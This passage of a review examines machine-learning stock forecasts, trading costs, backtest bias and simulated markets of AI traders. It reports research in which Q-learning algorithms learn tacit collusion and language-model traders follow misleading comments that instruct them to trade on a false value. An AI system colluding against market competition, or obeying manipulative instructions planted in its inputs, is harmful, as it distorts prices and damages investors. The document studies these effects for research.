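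Training the Chronos design from scratch on US returns worked much better than fine-tuning the public model, which casts doubt on the idea that patterns learned from sales, weather and electricity transfer to finance. But adding other data to a financial training set did help. Rahimikia and colleagues expanded the training data for the TimesFM design from US to global returns and added monthly company characteristics, each as a separate series. With 512 days of input, the model's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the company data with artificial curves still gave 7.07, so much of the benefit came from more varied data, regardless of its economic content. CatBoost did worse when trained on global returns.

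A good ranking did not require accurate forecasts. Toto, another foundation model, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 without any training on these data, although its R² was −111%. One change to the design of TimesFM raised the model's R² by 45 percentage points but lowered its Sharpe ratio by 3.66.

### Profits before costs

The 512-day CatBoost portfolio earned 47% a year, or 18.6 basis points per trading day. Rahimikia and colleagues subtracted 20 or 40 basis points a day from this return. In a third scenario, they charged about 11 basis points for large companies and 21 for small ones.

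| Model, 512 days of input | No costs | 20 points a day | 40 points a day | Cost by company size |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Linear regression | 4.82 | −0.57 | −5.96 | −0.01 |
| Chronos design, US returns | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM design, global returns and company data | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM design, global returns and artificial curves | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

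Every specification in their cost tables had a negative Sharpe ratio at a cost of 40 basis points. The size of a negative ratio is a poor guide to which model is better. At 40 basis points, linear regression would lose 56% a year and CatBoost 54%, but linear regression has the less negative ratio because its returns vary more. The figures for linear regression at 20 and 40 basis points are calculated from its gross return and volatility.

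These scenarios deduct a trading cost from each position every day, even if the fund keeps the position. A deduction of 20 basis points is realistic if the fund replaces its whole portfolio daily at 10 basis points per trade, because each replacement requires a sale and a purchase. If the fund replaces only half the portfolio, the same deduction corresponds to 20 basis points per trade. The tables therefore show how thin the margin is, but they do not measure what a fund could earn by trading less often.

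Most of the gross profit came from small companies. CatBoost earned 126% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 12.7 on the smallest quarter of stocks, but only 1.4% with a ratio of 0.16 on the largest quarter. The Chronos design trained on US returns did better than CatBoost on large companies, with a ratio of 0.82, but its 7.4% annual return amounts to only 2.9 basis points a day.

By the same arithmetic, CatBoost's small-company portfolio would still have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 after costs of 40 basis points a day. But small companies' shares often cost more than that to trade, and their wide bid-ask spreads create larger false reversals in recorded prices. Suppose dealers buy a share at $9.95 and sell it at $10.05. If one day's last trade is at $10.05 and the next day's is equally likely to be at either price, the share appears to fall by about 50 basis points on average, which is about the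 same as CatBoost's gross daily profit on small companies.

That match does not prove that the profit came from bid-ask spreads, and Rahimikia and colleagues do not separate this effect from real price changes. They cite a 2012 study in which Nagel found a Sharpe ratio of 8.44 for a simple daily strategy that bet on reversals in recorded prices. A ratio above 6 before costs therefore does not show that a model has found something new. The same question applies to results from abroad, such as those from Germany, where CatBoost's R² for daily returns reached 6.6%. That would be extraordinary for shares that investors can trade cheaply.

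A pattern can also show a gross profit because trading costs have kept traders from eliminating it. In the earlier example of competing traders, they stop buying when the remaining move is about as large as the cost of trading, so a gross profit close to that cost is expected even if traders have overlooked no opportunity. CatBoost's lead over linear regression in forecasting recorded returns does not show that investors could have profited from the additional signal, because training on recorded prices does not favor patterns that are cheap to exploit.

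Gu and colleagues' monthly forecasts leave more room for a profit after costs. The four-layer network's equal-weighted portfolio had a monthly turnover of about 114%. Even if that figure applies to the long and short sides separately, trading costs of 40 basis points would reduce the 3.3% monthly return by only about 0.9 percentage points. Small stocks often cost more to trade, especially in the early years, and short sellers also have to pay to borrow shares.

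The version that gave more weight to large companies would have been cheaper to trade, but it lost 33% in its worst month and 52% from peak to trough. Losses that large could drive away a fund's clients, which is one of the limits to arbitrage.

### Hindsight and repeated trials

Even if a researcher trains every model only on earlier returns, a backtest can use information that investors did not have. Gu and colleagues took their 94 characteristics from the academic literature, and many of them became well known only after the test period began in 1987. An investor then would have had to find them among many worthless candidates. Since returns on such predictors typically fell by more than half after publication, a 30-year average may also greatly overstate the returns still available.

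Gu and colleagues guarded against a simpler form of leakage by assuming that investors received quarterly accounts at least four months late and annual accounts at least six months late. In the study by Rahimikia and colleagues, the public foundation models may have been pretrained on data from part of the test period, yet most of them still did worse than CatBoost. The models trained from scratch do not have this leakage problem.

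Trying many strategies also inflates the best result. The best of 100 independent, worthless strategies will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 over ten years, or 0.46 over thirty. Luck therefore cannot explain the networks' ratio of 1.35 over thirty years, but it could explain the 12,000-parameter model's information ratio. That ratio is 2.4 standard errors above zero over about 90 years, and the best of 100 worthless strategies would typically reach 2.5 standard errors. Nagel's momentum rule has a better record, but Nagel designed it after seeing how the large model behaved, so it is not an independent test either.

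Rahimikia and colleagues trained five model sizes on four datasets and tested each with four input lengths, for 80 combinations. If all were equally good, the best might beat the average Sharpe ratio by about 0.5 through luck. The TimesFM design's lead over CatBoost is 1.23, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But investors could not have known in 2001 which combination would win, and CatBoost beat most of the others.

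Separate studies can also amount to repeated trials, even if no researcher runs extra models. *Real Time ML* (2024) observes that studies of machine learning and stock returns reach remarkably similar conclusions in favour of machine learning. Many of these studies use overlapping US data and predictors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of tests on fresh data would be.

An average over decades can hide a decline. Rahimikia and colleagues calculated Sharpe ratios for each year from 2001 to 2023 and found that they weakened towards the end of the period for CatBoost, linear models and neural networks. Retraining every year did not prevent this. More competition, cheaper trading and smaller distortions in recorded prices could all have contributed, but the backtests cannot separate their effects.

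## Simulated markets in which many traders use AI

Nobody can rerun the years since 2001 without AI traders to see whether profits would still have declined. In a simulated market, researchers can change how many traders use AI and keep everything else the same. But they have to assume how the simulated traders behave, so their results show what follows from those assumptions and do not measure the effect of AI on real prices.

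### A formula for the life of a signal

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how quickly a signal loses its value as more investors use AI. Their half-life is the time in which a newly discovered pattern loses half of its excess return:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{N\phi\rho a}{\lambda}$$

Without AI, the signal would fade at the rate $\theta$, and AI traders add $\delta$ to that rate. Of the $N$ institutions, a share $\phi$ use AI. The number $\rho$ measures how similar their models are, $a$ measures how aggressively they trade, and $\lambda$ measures how far an order moves the price.

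Meng and Chen set $\theta$ at 0.012 per month. Without AI, this gives a half-life of 58 months, at the low end of the 5–7 years they quote for the period before AI. With 70% adoption and a similarity of 0.6, they put today's half-life at 18 months. At that rate, a signal that earned 1% a month when traders discovered it would earn 0.25% a month three years later, compared with 0.65% without AI.

The 18 months are an assumption, however, because Meng and Chen choose $\delta$ (about 0.027) so that the formula gives that figure. Their evidence on hedge fund profits comes from simulated returns calibrated to the same fall in half-lives, so it could hardly contradict the model. Their finding that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024 also comes from simulated portfolios, which match statistics of real filings. They acknowledge that they have not shown a causal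 link between AI adoption and signal decay.

The formula also implies that each new AI trader shortens the half-life by less than the one before. If price impact stays constant, the half-life falls from 58 months to 27 as adoption rises from zero to 35%, then to 18 months at 70% and 14 at 100%. Meng and Chen prove that the curve is convex, which means that it flattens out, although they describe an effect that grows with each entrant.

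The formula's treatment of similarity and price impact is also doubtful. It implies that AI traders do not speed up the decay at all if $\rho$ is zero. But in the model's equations, all traders observe the signal, and $\rho$ governs only the errors they share. Traders with unrelated errors would still buy before the same predictable rise and so remove it. The formula also makes decay slower when orders move the price more. In the earlier example of competing traders, price impact does not affect the move that remains, because traders place smaller orders when each order moves the price more.

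The model is more useful for explaining retraining. An AI system that retrains on recent prices learns from data that other AI traders have already affected. With the numbers above, it would estimate only $\theta/(\theta+\delta)$, or 31%, of the signal's original effect. New patterns keep appearing, but above a certain level of adoption, trading weakens a signal faster than new mispricing can renew it. Traders who abandon that signal then crowd into others.

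### Language-model traders and the true value

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which traders bought and sold one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model.

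The average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily as the share of language-model traders rose. The table shows the gap that remained when every trader was a language model. The capability score comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

| Model | General capability score | Order size per point of mispricing | Remaining gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1330 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
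| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1378 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1467 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Wider use of AI brought prices closer to the true value, but using more capable models did not. The most capable of the three models left the largest gap between price and true value because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

This is also an easy test of whether AI removes signals. The language models received a noisy estimate of the true value in every round, so they did not have to find a pattern in the data. They also replaced traders who acted at random. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would probably have narrowed the gap as well.

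In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value explained, then measured how similar the rest was. If this remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between models, the average of $N$ models has a variance of

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

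Adding models shrinks only the first term. A single model's variance was 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. The correlation was higher between more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore diversify a market less than one would expect. But the 21 pairs in this analysis come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

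The traders' similar behaviour became harmful when they all read the same misleading news. Ross and colleagues added eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in the market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral comments, but under the misleading ones the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

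The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better.

### Public analysis and private discoveries

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, argues that better AI brings more interpretation of already available facts into prices, but less new information. An AI that finds a subtle pattern in published reports is interpreting available facts, whereas an investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders has learned something new.

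In a simple version of the model, an investor's position changes by $\beta/(\gamma v)$ for each unit of a private clue, where $\beta$ is how much the clue changes the expected payoff, $v$ is the remaining uncertainty, and $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, and a better AI has already inferred strong sales from published reports. The clue then adds less, so $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Uncertainty also falls, from 1 to 0.8, which on its own would lead the investor to take a larger position. The position change per unit of the clue still falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so less of what the investor discovered reaches the price.

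Shimao examined these effects in a market with an exact mathematical solution and in one where neural networks learned to trade.

| Change as advanced AI spreads | Exact solution | Neural networks |
|--|--|--|
| What the price adds for an observer with advanced AI | −13% | −7% |
| What the price adds for an observer with simple tools | +36% | +12% |
| A trader's benefit from upgrading to advanced AI | −56% | −44% |

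The rows about observers measure information in the exact solution but forecast accuracy in the neural market, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The benefit of upgrading is the result most directly related to signal removal. In the exact solution, this benefit depends on how much the better model can learn about the payoff beyond what the price and the trader's other information already reveal. The benefit falls, which means that prices leave less for a better model to find in public data. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's result, the smaller benefit limits how much traders will spend on information.

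Shimao also used real data to forecast company earnings for 58,807 company-quarter combinations. Adding the share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return cut a simple model's squared error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. This fits the idea that prices can substitute for analysis. But the test does not compare markets with more and less AI trading, so it does not measure AI's effect on prices.

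### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Traders remove less of a signal if they avoid competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simple learning algorithms can come to avoid competing without any agreement or communication. They extended Kyle's model to several traders who know an asset's value and trade repeatedly. Each trader uses Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates the scores by trial and error.

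When there is little random trading, each algorithm can infer from the last price how aggressively the others traded. The algorithms learn to place small orders while that price stays near its usual level. After a large deviation, they all trade aggressively for a round or two, which lowers everyone's profits and so discourages large orders. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits disappeared.

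When there is a lot of random trading, the algorithms trade less aggressively because they learn badly. If a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the algorithm gives that action a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low even though large orders are profitable on average. A lucky gain distorts the score for less time, because the algorithm keeps using the action and its score returns to a realistic level. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

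When there was little random trading, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn, so their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. The earlier example of a known 50-basis-point rise illustrates how this could affect forecasters. Two competing traders would leave 23 points of the rise. If they captured 75% of a cartel's extra profit, they would leave 27, and the R² would increase from 5.2% to 6.6%. Nine traders who captured the same share would leave 22 points instead of 14, and the R² would be 4.6% instead of 1.9%. But in the theoretical version of the model, collusion becomes harder as the number of traders grows.

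Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. All their traders use the same algorithm with identical settings, and a firm with a better algorithm could take the profit that the others leave. Dou and colleagues reply that upgrading would provoke rivals to do the same until nobody earned much, so firms have a reason to keep their algorithms simple. That argument requires restraint from every firm that could enter the market. The nine traders in the earlier example had the same reason for restraint but still gained by abandoning it.

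Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the study rules out such an agreement. The objection matters legally, but a forecaster only needs to know whether traders leave part of the signal in the price.

Learning algorithms may also preserve price patterns by keeping trading expensive. In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, Colliard describes work with Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo on algorithms that set the prices at which dealers buy and sell. These algorithms stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices. As in the example of competing traders, higher trading costs leave more of a pattern in the price.

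### Shared mistakes as a new signal

AI could even add predictable patterns to prices. *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026) argues that individual investors who rely on similar chatbots will make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose a popular chatbot misinterprets a company's results, and its users push the share from $100 to $104 although its value has not changed. If the price later returns to $100, anyone who recognised the mistake could have predicted the fall of almost 4%. A fund might recognise it by asking the same chatbot the same question. If enough funds did this, their trades would remove the pattern, unless the share was hard to sell short.

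Alsahli offers an argument without measurements, and experiments have given conflicting results on how uniformly language models behave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) covers a different setting, simulating decisions that can lead to a bank run. Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely and were more prone to extreme runs than language models, whose behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

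The wording of the news can also change which models trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put 15 agents in each simulated market, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of language models. When they added an explanation to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across 30 pairs of markets, the agents' combined orders changed from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

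They then ran a preregistered study of six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to identical facts. The comments shifted an average of 21% of active trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% in a repetition with different wording. The same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study does not estimate whether prices became more or less accurate. But it suggests that $\rho$, which Meng and Chen treat as a fixed property of the models, can change from one headline to the next.

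### Warnings from central banks

Central banks worry more about many AI systems selling at once than about forecasting. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to study what makes agents herd. In April, the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

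Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, also raised the possibility of collusion.

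In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) asks supervisors to find out which firms use AI and whether synchronised strategies make asset prices move together. A reprint on interest.co.nz includes a warning that regulation could make the problem worse if supervisors implicitly favour a few approved AI providers, because more firms would then depend on the same systems and might fail together.

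### Data that could test the models

The simulations make different predictions about what happens after public news, which researchers could check in real prices.

| If AI traders mainly | First price reaction | Later returns |
|--|--|--|
| Compete on the same signal | Nearly complete | Little left to predict |
| Hold back | Too small | Continue in the same direction |
| Share a mistake | Too large or in the wrong direction | Reverse |

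A researcher would also need to know where AI trading is heavier. Meng and Chen suggest comparing funds that already traded on text with other funds, before and after releases such as ChatGPT in November 2022. They also propose using changes in cloud computing prices, which affect the cost of AI but should have little direct effect on share returns. They list the results they expect from both tests but give no estimates.

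One proposal for measuring how similar AI funds are is to count how often two funds change their holdings of a share in the same direction. The count would use large US managers' filings, which appear only once a quarter and leave out short positions, so it would miss most short-term trading. Regulators' records of individual orders would be far better if they showed which model, if any, made each decision.

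Interruptions to AI services are closer to an experiment. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a 2025 study of trading around ChatGPT outages, and Meng and Chen cite another that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. If language models help prices adjust to news, prices should adjust more slowly during an outage, and the returns that follow should be easier to predict. But an outage of a few hours is too short to show whether AI has shortened a signal's half-life from five years to 18 months.
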